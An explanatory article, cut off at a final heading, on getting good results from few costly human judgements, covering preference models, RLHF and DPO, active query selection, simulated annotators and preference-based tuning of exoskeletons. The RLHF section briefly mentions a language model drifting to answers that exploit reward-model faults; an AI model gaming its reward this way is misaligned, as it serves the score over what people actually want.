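# Query efficiency when human evaluation, not generation, is the binding cost

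## When judging costs more than generating

Developers improve AI systems by producing outputs, finding out which ones are good, and changing the system accordingly. A language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, might produce answers to a question, drafts of an advertisement or whole reports. A computer can check some outputs on its own, by running code or comparing a sum with the known answer. It cannot settle whether an explanation is clear or an advertisement is persuasive, because that depends on how people respond when they read it. Query efficiency means getting a good result from few human judgements. A *query* is one request for a judgement, usually "which of these two is better?", and the *evaluation budget* is the number of judgements, or the money or time for them, available to a project.

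*TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) describes advertising agencies that often spent weeks producing a slate of advertisements and then days to weeks testing them. Generative models have cut production to minutes, but testing still requires a live campaign or a consumer survey. Similarly, in biology, the AI system AlphaFold proposes a protein's structure quickly, but laboratory work on what the protein does remains slow. *TextBO* therefore separates *generation efficiency*, how good a result a method reaches per candidate or model call, from *evaluation efficiency*, how good a result it reaches per costly judgement.

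### What a project pays for

A simple cost model covers most of the ground:

total cost = (candidates × cost per candidate) + (judgements × cost per judgement) + fixed costs

Fixed costs include writing the instructions, recruiting the judges and building their interface. Judging also causes delays, which are hard to measure in money. A method that uses earlier answers to choose its next queries has to wait for those answers. If every round takes a week regardless of size, ten rounds of 100 queries take ten weeks, while one round of 1,000 takes one week.

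To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose a project plans 1,000 queries and generates 16 candidates for each, at $0.01 per candidate and $5 per judgement. The 16,000 candidates cost $160 and the 1,000 judgements cost $5,000. Doubling the number of candidates adds $160. Generating candidates for all 1,000 prompts but sending people only the 500 most useful comparisons saves $2,500. Doing both reduces the total from $5,160 to $2,820. Since one judgement costs as much as 500 candidates, the extra 16,000 candidates pay for themselves once they spare 32 judgements.

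The conclusion depends on the prices. In the example, judging and generation cost the same when each candidate costs about 31 cents to generate, and above that price generation costs more. This can happen when each candidate is a long piece of work. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), people compared complete data analyses by AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with software tools. Each candidate was a report with its code, files and execution log, which can easily cost more than a cent to generate.

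Human comparisons vary widely in price, and the example's $5 is well within the range. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of one piece of human preference data, as of 2026, on the order of $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, compared with less than $0.01 for the same judgement from a model. Experts cost more. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to assess model-written legal work, and each comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they had recruited them, or roughly $4 or $32 per comparison. These values are imputed, since many of the lawyers were not paid.

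Even when each judgement is cheap, settling a question can be expensive if it takes many judgements. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar different models' open-ended answers are, collected 25 judgements on each of its 500 pairs. Annotators earned about $15 an hour on average. Assuming a comparison takes one minute, each judgement would cost 25 cents and each pair $6.25.

Fixed costs and delay can matter as much as the unit price. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 with a data company, an amount he considers small. The data arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are spent largely on calibrating the work, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. The judgements can also go out of date, because the most useful comparisons are between outputs of the model being trained or a close relative. A team that has changed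 its model may therefore have to buy new ones. Daniel Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimates that high-quality human data costs more than compute in the later stages of training.

A project can use fewer human judgements by asking better questions, getting more information from each answer, or replacing some human answers with cheaper ones. Asking better questions means choosing the comparisons likely to be most useful, which requires methods described later.

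Asking for a ranking can get more from each answer. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) points out that a ranking of k texts implies k(k−1)/2 comparisons, so ranking five texts gives ten. How much this saves depends on how effort is measured. The study counts a ranking and a single comparison equally, as one call to a model, but a person takes longer to read five texts than two. Any misreading that affects the ranking also carries over into the comparisons drawn from it.

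Asking annotators for their reasons is another way to get more information from each answer. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, showed a language model examples of one annotator's past choices and had it predict that annotator's other choices. Adding the annotator's spoken explanations raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Explanations took roughly five times as long per item to collect, which is a lot of extra time for gains of that size. But going from four examples to eight added almost nothing, so in this setting collecting more choices without explanations would not have been a better use of the time.

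*RLTHF* (2025) describes a method in which a model labels most of the comparisons and people correct the labels that are most likely wrong. An *automated rater* is a model that grades outputs in place of people or alongside them.

### Comparisons and scores

In a *pairwise comparison*, a judge sees two items and says which is better. Some interfaces allow a tie, and many ask how strong the preference is, such as on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers commonly reduce this rating to a plain choice before training on it. The format is popular because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

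Comparing outputs can also work better than scoring them. For each of 30 legal tasks, Yang and colleagues prompted a model to write at three levels of quality, then had lawyers either compare the outputs or score them against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The comparisons favoured the higher-level output 66.9% of the time, while the rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time. Each rubric score took a median of 4.73 minutes, more than twice as long as a comparison. Some of the comparisons' accuracy is suspect because the higher-level outputs were generally longer. After reversing the lengths in 300 matched comparisons, Yang and colleagues estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' edge over chance was associated with length, though length may be part of what makes a legal memo good. Comparing is also not always faster. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative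 Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about ten seconds to rate a caption and were not significantly faster at comparing, which requires about twice the reading.

To turn a pile of comparisons into scores, researchers mostly use the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each item a score s and sets the chance that A beats B to

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

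The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in scores, often written σ(s_A − s_B). If A has a score of 1.5 and B has a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and A should win 73.1% of the time. The *preference margin* δ is the distance of that rate from one half, here 0.231. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the win rates unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter.

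Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. It needs fewer votes largely because it can infer results for pairs that nobody has compared. If C has a score of −0.5, the model gives B a 73.1% chance of beating C and A an 88.1% chance, even with no votes on A against C. Sun and colleagues ranked 12 language models this way from 2,038 votes. That averages only about 31 votes for each of the 66 pairs, but every vote on a language model helps to estimate its rank against all the others. They also added a penalty on extreme scores to stabilize the estimates for language models with few votes.

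The inference is sound only if one score per item describes people's choices. A single score cannot represent a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and it treats all judges as interchangeable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) discuss a common fix for the second problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The fix multiplies the difference in scores by a number β for each judge. With a difference of 1, a judge with β = 2 picks the higher-scored item 88.1% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 only 62.2%. This allows for careless judges but not for judges who want opposite things, and ignoring such differences can bias the estimated scores.

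### From choices to a trained model

A dozen scores are enough to rank a dozen systems. Training a model takes more, because it will produce answers that nobody has compared, and a *reward model* is needed to score those. Developers typically take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on human choices so that the preferred answer in each pair gets the higher number. This uses the Bradley–Terry model again, but the score is now a function r(x, y) of the prompt x and the answer y. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers using only computation.

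*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) puts that to use. Developers first train the language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between the model's own answers, fit a reward model, and adjust the language model so that it produces answers with high reward. What they maximise in this last step is

average reward − τ × (divergence from the earlier model)

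The divergence measures how far the language model's probabilities for different answers have moved from their starting values, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the language model can drift to answers that exploit faults in the reward model and that people would not like.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. For the objective above, theory gives the exact form of the best possible model, and Liu and colleagues show how turning that formula around expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities: r equals τ times the logarithm of (new probability of the answer ÷ old probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In a comparison the shared term cancels. Writing β for τ, as is customary in DPO (it has nothing to do with the β of an individual judge), the Bradley–Terry formula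 becomes

P(preferred beats rejected) = σ( β × [log(new ÷ old) for the preferred answer − log(new ÷ old) for the rejected one] )

and developers adjust the language model directly to make the choices in their data as probable as they can. With β = 0.1, for example, a model that has become ten times likelier to give the preferred answer and ten times less likely to give the rejected one assigns the human choice a probability of 61.3%.

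DPO is simpler to run, but it mainly saves computation and engineering. The survey suggests that an explicit reward model can have the advantage when sample efficiency, the amount learned per comparison, is a primary concern.

### Choosing what to ask

*Active learning* uses the answers so far to choose the next query, whereas the ordinary procedure draws comparisons at random. A *surrogate model*, which is a quick-to-run statistical model of human judgement, predicts how people would judge any candidate and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An *acquisition function* uses the prediction and its uncertainty to score each possible query. The procedure puts the highest-scoring query to a person, updates the surrogate with the answer, and repeats.

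A widely used acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. Suppose one advertisement has a predicted score of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has a predicted score of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.20. With a multiple of 1, the totals are 0.65 and 0.70, so the procedure tests the second advertisement, which looks worse but might turn out to be much better. With a multiple of 0.5, the totals are 0.625 and 0.60, so it tests the first. Using such a loop to find the best candidate in few trials is called Bayesian optimisation.

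The upper confidence bound suits a search for one winner, but getting accurate scores for all the options, as for a reward model, requires a different acquisition function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B with probability p, the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), as the lecture slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explain. That product is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so comparisons with a predictable winner provide very little information. According to the slides, well-chosen comparisons could save 80% of the annotation cost, with the largest gains expected when prompts are diverse, the pool of possible queries is large and the budget is below about 10,000.

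Two nearly identical answers also split people evenly, but a vote between them reveals almost nothing about what people value. The full formula therefore multiplies p(1 − p) by a term for how much the two answers differ in the features the reward model uses.

A prediction of 50% may reflect *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data would remove, or noise, because people disagree about the pair or the same person wavers. Take two pairs, both with a prediction of 50%. For the first, half of the reward functions that fit the data so far give option A a 95% chance of being preferred, and the other half give it 5%. A single answer is strong evidence for one half over the other and yields about 0.71 bits of information out of a possible 1. For the second pair, every plausible reward function gives 50%, so the answer yields no information. Stanford's slides describe the ideal query as one where the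 "model is uncertain, but human can give a clear answer". A rule that uses only the predicted percentage treats both pairs the same, so it will keep requesting judgments on pairs like the second.

Human judgments are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden, and they favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. If their preferences were equally strong on every pair, this would mean they chose the response they usually favour 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The researchers tested models only on the "much better" verdicts because the "slightly better" ones were too inconsistent. Experts also disagree with one another. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues about which quality level was better in 66.2% of cases, though they generally saw different versions of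 the outputs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Simulated annotators

To find out whether one way of choosing queries beats another, researchers have to run both, preferably many times with different random starts. Few can afford to do that with people, so they often use a *simulated annotator*, a model that stands in for the human judges. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential set. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones. They worked well for comparing training methods, which ranked almost the same in simulation as with real human feedback (a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement).

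That result took some care to get. A single prompt to the model GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another (66%), but its judgments varied less than a crowd's. Experiments that relied on it could therefore give qualitatively different results from experiments with people, especially on over-optimisation, the point at which further training against a reward model makes the answers worse. Dubois and colleagues added variability by mixing 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts and flipping a quarter of the answers at random. Variability is particularly important when testing methods for choosing queries, because much of their task is to distinguish noise in the judgments from what the model has yet to learn, which is too easy with a noiseless judge.

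Random flips do not reproduce real people's tastes. Sun and colleagues gave 500 of their human-judged pairs to three model judges. People chose the analysis with more figures 13.0% more often than the model judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often, while the model judges leaned towards analyses with more tool calls and more generated files. Models match individuals even less well. He and colleagues found that a model without examples of a person's past choices predicted that person's verdict (A, B or neutral) 45.2% of the time on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness, where guessing would give 33.3%. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, and model-made data the reverse. More answers average out noise but not bias, so a larger simulation would not remove the bias.

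High agreement with people is also weaker reassurance than it sounds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes answer without a settled view, and that a model which matches such answers has matched nothing of value. Simulated annotators also reply at once and need no contract, so an experiment that halves the number of simulated queries by asking in fifty small rounds may show a saving that a team that receives human judgments weekly could not achieve.

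## Fitting an exoskeleton by asking the wearer: preferential Bayesian optimisation

A powered exoskeleton is a wearable robot with motors at the joints. One, Atalante, walks for people with impaired legs, and its operator has to choose how long, wide and quick the steps should be. A computer can prepare a library of stable gaits in advance, so producing another candidate takes almost no effort, but a person has to walk in a gait to find out whether it is comfortable. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) also recorded their wearers' energy use. It did not predict which gaits the wearers preferred, because the exoskeleton does the work of walking.

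Wearers answer on the spot, unlike annotators who deliver weekly batches, so a method can use each answer to choose the next query without delay. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation* does this by estimating a person's hidden utility for every setting from comparisons alone, then using the estimate to search for the best setting. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani published the underlying statistical model in 2005. Eric Brochu and colleagues built a search on it in 2007 for people choosing the look of materials in computer graphics, and Javier González and colleagues named the approach in 2017.

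### Estimating utility from a comparison

Take one parameter, step length, and write f(x) for the wearer's utility at step length x. The method starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over f before anyone has walked. The usual choice is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the utilities of all the step lengths as jointly normal, with an average of zero and correlations that fall with distance:

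correlation of f(x) and f(x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

The length scale ℓ sets how smooth the curve should be. With a length scale of 3 cm, as in the 2019 study, and step lengths of 9, 12, 15 and 18 cm, the correlation is 0.61 between neighbouring settings, 0.14 between settings two places apart, and 0.01 between the two extremes. So an answer about 12 cm is good evidence about 15 cm but weak evidence about 18 cm.

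Next comes the *likelihood*, the probability of a choice given the utilities. The model assumes that each walk leaves an impression equal to the gait's utility plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and that the wearer picks the gait with the better impression. Then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 is there because noise enters twice, once for each gait. The curve looks much like the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model. The same group later switched to the logistic version, which is more forgiving of a surprising answer, because it worked better in practice.

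Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of all the answers so far to give the *posterior*, the updated distribution over f. The product is no longer normal and has no convenient formula, so researchers usually replace it with a normal distribution that matches it near its peak, the Laplace approximation. They find the most probable utilities by minimising

½ fᵀK⁻¹f − (sum of the log-probabilities of the observed choices)

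where K is the table of prior covariances. The first term penalises curves that the prior makes unlikely, and the second penalises curves that contradict the answers. How sharply the total rises around its minimum gives the uncertainty. (A large reward model does not come with an uncertainty of this kind, and estimating one is a separate problem.)

To see the update at work, give each utility a prior standard deviation of 1 and set the noise so that √2 σ = 1. The wearer walks at 9 cm and 12 cm and prefers 12. The calculation gives the following, with sums taken before rounding:

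| Step length | Estimated utility | Uncertainty | Estimate plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cm | −0.21 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 12 cm | 0.21 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| 15 cm | 0.26 | 0.96 | 1.21 |
| 18 cm | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

The untested 15 cm gets a slightly higher estimate than the winning 12 cm, because a smooth curve that rises from 9 to 12 probably keeps rising for a while. The uncertainty has hardly changed, and allowing for it, the model gives 12 cm a 63% chance of beating 9 cm if the wearer compares them again, up from 50%.

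### Choosing the next pair

The last column of the table is an upper confidence bound with a multiple of 1. It ranks 15 cm first and 12 cm second, so a search that takes the top two would compare those. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a version of this rule for a hip exoskeleton in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*. They computed the bound with two multiples, a larger one to pick a more exploratory setting and a smaller one to pick a safer setting to compare it with. They also shrank the multiples as answers came in, to move from exploring to exploiting. At their chosen rate, though, the multiples fall by only about a tenth over 20 comparisons, so any such shift must come mostly from the shrinking uncertainty.

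*Thompson sampling* draws one complete utility curve at random from the posterior and picks the setting where that curve is highest, instead of adding a bonus for uncertainty. In the example, 18 cm has a lower estimate than 12 cm but is higher in about 46% of draws, so the method tries it fairly often. As answers accumulate, the draws become more alike and the chosen settings vary less. CoSpar, the method in the 2019 study, selects gaits this way.

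A third rule, the *expected utility of the best option*, selects the pair of settings whose better member has the highest expected utility. In the example, 12 cm against 18 cm scores highest, at 0.67, while 12 cm against 15 cm scores 0.59. The utilities of 12 cm and 15 cm are strongly correlated, so if one is disappointing, the other probably is too. With 12 cm and 18 cm, at least one is more likely to be good. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, when people compared summaries or photographs.

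Suppose the wearer compares 12 cm with 18 cm and again prefers 12. The four estimates become 0.02, 0.52, 0.24 and −0.26. Now 12 cm ranks first and 15 cm, which the wearer has not tried, ranks second. Under the model, there is a 64% chance that 12 cm suits this wearer better than 15 cm, so comparing them is still worthwhile.

With exoskeletons, the number of walks each answer takes also matters. If every query uses two new gaits, 20 walks yield ten comparisons. CoSpar instead had wearers compare each gait with the one just before it, so 20 walks yielded 19. In simulations with a fixed budget of 150 walks, the variant that used two new gaits per query did worst. Comparing each new gait with several earlier ones would produce more answers per walk, but people had trouble remembering more than two gaits.

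### Trials with wearers

CoSpar also used wearers' suggestions, which required no extra walking. After each trial, wearers could ask for a step that was longer or shorter by 10% or 20% of the range, and the method recorded the suggested gait as preferred to the one they had just tried. In simulations, suggestions helped in every variant. They are a restricted form of the free-text feedback that people can give on written work.

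Three able-bodied people tested CoSpar on 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. Within five walks, the model had narrowed the preferred range considerably. After 20 walks, each wearer tried the gaits with the highest, middling and lowest estimated utility, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three ranked the gaits in the same order as the model, which would happen by guessing only once in 216 times. Still, the test was easy, because it compared the supposed best gait with the supposed worst. The researchers also tuned two parameters at once, but with only one of the three wearers.

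CoSpar becomes harder to compute as parameters are added, because it updates its estimate for every combination of values after every answer, and six parameters with ten values each make a million combinations. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with LineCoSpar, which draws a line in a random direction through the setting that currently looks best and considers only points on that line and settings that already have feedback. The number of points grows by at most two per walk, however many parameters there are. This let the team tune step length, duration, width and height and two pelvis tilts together.

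Later studies moved to lighter hip exoskeletons, which assist people who can walk on their own. The settings describe a torque profile, which is how hard the motors push and when in each stride. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted sum of six features and searched among 40 random profiles. This left only six weights to learn, but a weighted sum always peaks at one end of a feature's range, so it cannot represent a wearer who prefers a middle value. Liu and colleagues kept the Gaussian process but drew 90% of their candidates from the region where its estimates were already high.

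| Study | Settings tuned | Wearers | Judgements per run | Time | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, CoSpar | 1 | 3 | 19 comparisons | Wearers ended each walk themselves | Blind ranking of three gaits: all wearers matched the model |
| Tucker and colleagues, LineCoSpar | 6 | 6 | Up to 29 comparisons | About an hour, after an hour of set-up | Against random gaits: 20 of 24 choices matched |
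| Ramella and colleagues | 6 | 8 | 12 comparisons | 45 seconds per comparison | Against altered versions: four wearers failed on rise time |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 | 5 | 20 comparisons | 20.6 minutes on average, including the check | Against random profiles: 90.7% of choices matched |

The 36 LineCoSpar walks took an hour, or about 100 seconds each, including rests and repeats. Ramella and colleagues used a stricter timetable of 20 seconds with one profile, five seconds without assistance, and 20 seconds with the other, so that wearers would answer before they forgot the first profile. At that pace, 12 comparisons take nine minutes of walking.

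The success rates are hard to compare because the chosen settings were tested against different alternatives. In the LineCoSpar study, wearers did not know that the validation had begun, which is a good precaution. Four of the six preferred the supposedly best gait in all four comparisons, a fifth did in three, and the sixth did in only one, so the search seems to have failed for that wearer. Liu and colleagues give the number of validation comparisons per run as two in one place and five in another, but their percentages fit five, which would make 136 matches out of 150. Matches were less frequent when the random profile resembled the chosen one. A high score against random alternatives therefore shows that a method has found a decent region, but is weak evidence that it has found the best setting there.

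Ramella and colleagues set a harder test by changing the preferred profile slightly and asking again. Most wearers stuck with the original when the size or timing of the peak changed, but four did not stick with it when the rise time (how long the torque takes to build up) changed. The researchers attribute this to people being less sensitive to rise time once the peak is right. If so, more comparisons about rise time would have been wasted. But twelve comparisons may also have been too few to learn the preferred rise time, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

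None of these checks compared the personalised setting with a sensible default, which is what a clinic would otherwise use. Liu and colleagues found that assisted walking took 14.5% to 15.4% less energy than unassisted walking, in tests with two or three people. They had no untuned profile for comparison, so we can't tell how much of that reduction came from asking the wearer. Every wearer in the table was able-bodied, and Tucker and colleagues expected people with paraplegia, for whom a machine like Atalante is meant, to have different preferences.

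A preferred setting may also hold for only one walking speed, and asking again at every speed multiplies the queries. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, instead added speed or load to the inputs of the Gaussian process, so that an answer at one speed also counts, with less weight, at nearby speeds. They tested this on existing data from nine healthy adults with ankle and elbow exoskeletons. With five trials per condition, sharing answers across conditions raised the correlation between the model's estimates and those from the full data from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. Learning each condition separately would have needed about eight trials for the ankle and six for the elbow to do as well. In simulations where preferences changed abruptly between conditions, sharing made the estimates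 worse. The researchers have not yet shown a benefit when the method chooses the trials during a live session.

### Are comparisons as good as scores?

In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) proved that a search based on comparisons needs the same order of queries as one based on scores. This holds even though a comparison yields at most one bit, and a score out of 100 appears to contain far more.

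Their result concerns *regret*, the amount lost by trying settings other than the best one. For a query that compares A and B, it is

regret = ( P(best beats A) + P(best beats B) − 1 ) / 2

If A and B are both as good as the best setting, the best setting would beat each of them half the time and the regret is zero. If the best setting would beat A 70% of the time and B 60% of the time, the regret is 0.15. The cumulative regret is the sum of these values over T queries. It matters physically to the wearer, who has to walk in every poor setting the search tries.

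Kayal and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the cumulative regret of their method grows no faster than

√( Γ(T) × T )

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Γ(T) is the *maximum information gain*, which measures how much T well-chosen queries could reveal about the utility curve. For smooth curves like those in the example, it grows only as a power of log T, so the average regret per query shrinks roughly like 1/√T. The best methods that use numerical scores have the same bound. An earlier bound for comparisons was Γ(T) × κ² × √T. For rougher curves, that can grow as fast as T itself, in which case it does not even guarantee that the search improves.

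The quantity κ reflects how little can be learned from comparing two settings when one is much better than the other. It is the largest value, over all pairs, of 1 divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the pair's difference in utility. For two equally good settings, 1 divided by the slope is 4. If utilities range from −5 to 5, the pair with the largest difference raises κ above 22,028, and the earlier bound contains κ².

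The new method avoids most of this inefficiency by working in rounds. Within a round, it repeatedly asks about the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. At the end of the round, it fits the model and drops every setting that is unlikely to be the best. The remaining settings are close in quality, so later rounds mostly compare nearly equal settings. The choice of pairs within a round does not depend on the answers in that round, so a team could send the whole list to many judges at once. A budget of 10,000 queries would be split into five rounds, the first two with 100 and 1,000 queries, which suits a team that has to wait a week for each batch of answers.

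"Same order" means that, as the target gets stricter, the required numbers of comparisons and scores grow at the same rate. For a smooth curve, finding a setting that the best one would beat no more than 55% of the time takes on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 queries, and tightening the limit to 52.5% takes four times as many. These figures omit constant and logarithmic factors, which can differ greatly between comparisons and scores. κ disappears from the growth rate but still affects the first round, and the bound applies only once T exceeds a certain minimum. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect 20 comparisons in an exoskeleton to be as informative as 20 scores. Comparing two new gaits also requires two walks, whereas scoring a gait requires one.

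The claim that no method could do substantially better is less secure than the bound itself. It relies on a known lower limit for numerical scores with normally distributed noise, but the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to a different noise distribution. Kayal and colleagues call the argument informal. Their experiments used artificial functions and Yelp restaurant ratings rather than live judges. The method had lower regret than its main rival in all of them, but it explored heavily at first, so an exoskeleton wearer would have to try many bad gaits early on.

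The theory also assumes that scores are as reliable as comparisons. In practice, people's use of a rating scale shifts over time, so comparisons may lose less information relative to scores than the bit count suggests.

### When the judge tires, changes or cannot choose

All of this assumes that each person has one fixed utility curve and treats every departure from it as random noise. Ou and colleagues describe several ways people break that assumption. Their aims can change during the search, their preferences can run in a cycle, and they can have no preference at all. Ou and colleagues tabulate nine optimisation methods, of which one models indifference and none models a person who cannot decide.

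Wearers often report no preference when a search is working, because the remaining candidates become more and more alike. CoSpar and LineCoSpar discard these reports, even though they are evidence that the two gaits are about equally good. Liu and colleagues instead record each one as two opposing votes, one for each gait, which lowers the model's uncertainty about the pair and moves the search on to other settings.

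Baek and colleagues build ties into the likelihood. Write Δ for the difference in utility, σ for the noise on that difference and ε for the smallest difference that a person reliably notices. Then

P(A preferred) = Φ( (Δ − ε) / σ )

P(B preferred) = Φ( (−Δ − ε) / σ )

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With their values of ε = 0.15 and σ = 0.20, two equally good settings produce a tie 55% of the time. When A is better by 0.3, the wearer prefers A 77% of the time and reports a tie 21% of the time.

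Being unable to choose is different from finding two things equal. A wearer might find one gait steadier and the other less tiring, but not know how to weigh steadiness against fatigue. Treating this as a tie would lead the model to estimate with high confidence that the utilities match, when the wearer has not formed a view. Ou and colleagues therefore put an "I don't know" option on all six interfaces they tested. They recruited 360 people online to adjust either news summaries or photo colours, with 30 people for each combination of task and interface. The work appeared in October 2026 but dates from 2022, so its summaries came from a language model that is now very old, though this should matter less for the results about how people answer.

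People ranking several options answered "I don't know" more often when the interface did not allow ties than when it did. Some of those answers were presumably ties. An interface that offers only A or B would record an arbitrary choice whenever someone found the options equal or didn't know, and the model would treat that choice as a real preference.

In the same experiment, people took longer over a list than over a pair, but no longer per item. The pairwise interface led to quicker decisions per item and fewer rounds than a slider for rating one item at a time. Ou and colleagues recommend a ranking in which people can also show how far apart the items are, or pairs when the aim is a fast decision. Their results support the ranking for photographs, where it produced higher estimated utility than every other interface. For summaries, it had no significant advantage over the other rankings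 and the plain pairwise interface came out ahead, so the recommendation seems too general.

Fatigue limits how many queries a wearer can answer. Liu and colleagues gave wearers a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and kept sessions under two hours a day. Rest keeps people attentive, but tiredness can also change which setting is best, since someone with tired muscles may want more help. In their elbow experiment, Baek and colleagues deliberately tired participants to different degrees and included the level of fatigue in the model as another condition, like the load. The model can then predict some of the variation that would otherwise look like noise, but this requires a measure of fatigue, which most projects lack.

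Learning has a similar effect. The LineCoSpar wearers had never used an exoskeleton, and a step that feels alarming in the first ten minutes may feel normal by the end of the hour. The standard model weights all answers equally, so it averages a wearer's early preferences with their later ones. Tucker and colleagues left preferences that change over time to future work. Like Liu and colleagues, they ran their validation straight after the search, so neither study shows whether wearers would make the same choice the next day.

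### Finding one user's preferred answer

The same approach can personalise the output of a language or image model. Candidate answers to a user's question take the place of the exoskeleton's settings, and the aim is to find the answer that user likes best. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this, UserAlign, which leaves the model unchanged.

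UserAlign first generates a varied pool of 20 texts or 40 images. Another model describes the content of each candidate with a list of numbers, 64 for a text and 512 for an image. The user's utility for a candidate is a weighted sum of those numbers, with unknown weights, and the Bradley–Terry model links utilities to choices. The method keeps the set of weights that are still plausible. Each query pairs the candidate that looks best under the current estimate with the one that could beat it by the largest margin under any plausible weights. When that margin falls below a threshold, the search stops and the user gets the current best candidate.

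The textbook version of the plausible set shrinks slowly because it allows for the chance that any answer was a mistake. UserAlign assumes no mistakes. If a user prefers a stew to a salad, it discards every set of weights that would score the salad higher, so each answer can remove a large part of the remaining possibilities. However, one careless click can permanently discard the user's true weights. If no weights fit all the answers, the method uses its best estimate. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that sessions are short and tastes are stable within them. That is plausible for a few minutes, though *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found people inconsistent over three days.

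The researchers tested the method on 960 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half played a described character and half followed their own taste. Unlike the exoskeleton studies in the table above, this one had a control group whose comparisons were random pairs. At the end, people compared the selected answer with the one that the model would have given by default. These are the percentages who preferred the selected answer, among those following their own taste:

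| Task | Comparisons | Candidate picked at random | Selected after random pairs | Selected by UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice | 5 | 43.8 | 73.3 | 79.2 |
| Food advice | 10 | 43.8 | 76.7 | 85.8 |
| Images | 10 | 42.3 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| Images | 20 | 42.3 | 79.2 | 82.4 |

Most of the benefit came from asking the user for comparisons, even random ones. For food advice, ten random comparisons raised the preference rate by 33 percentage points over a random candidate, and choosing the comparisons well added another nine. For images, the gains were 37 and three points. The standard errors are between three and four points, so the true benefit of choosing comparisons for images could be zero. UserAlign did better when people played a character, reaching 89.2% on food and 90.0% on images, against 78.3% and 81.5% for random pairs. People probably answer more consistently from a short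 written description than from their own tastes, which suits a method that makes no allowance for mistaken answers.

A session took about 7.5 minutes on average and paid the participant $1.80. That is cheap for a study, but 7.5 minutes is a long time for someone who wants a dinner recommendation, and UserAlign starts from scratch with every new question. Pădurean and colleagues suggest reusing information about the user from earlier questions. The pool of 20 texts is also complete before the first comparison, so the user's answers can select the best of them but can't be used to generate a better one.

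## Optimising advertisements and designs with a language model's help

An advertiser wants to learn from each test and produce something better for the next one, and a language model can help at more than one stage. In Kang and Yoganarasimhan's method, TextBO, a model revises an advertisement many times and screens the revisions itself, so that customers see only the ones it selects. In LILO, a model uses a person's written comments to infer which past results that person would prefer. Both methods use model calls in place of some human judgements, which are harder to obtain.

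### The search between tests

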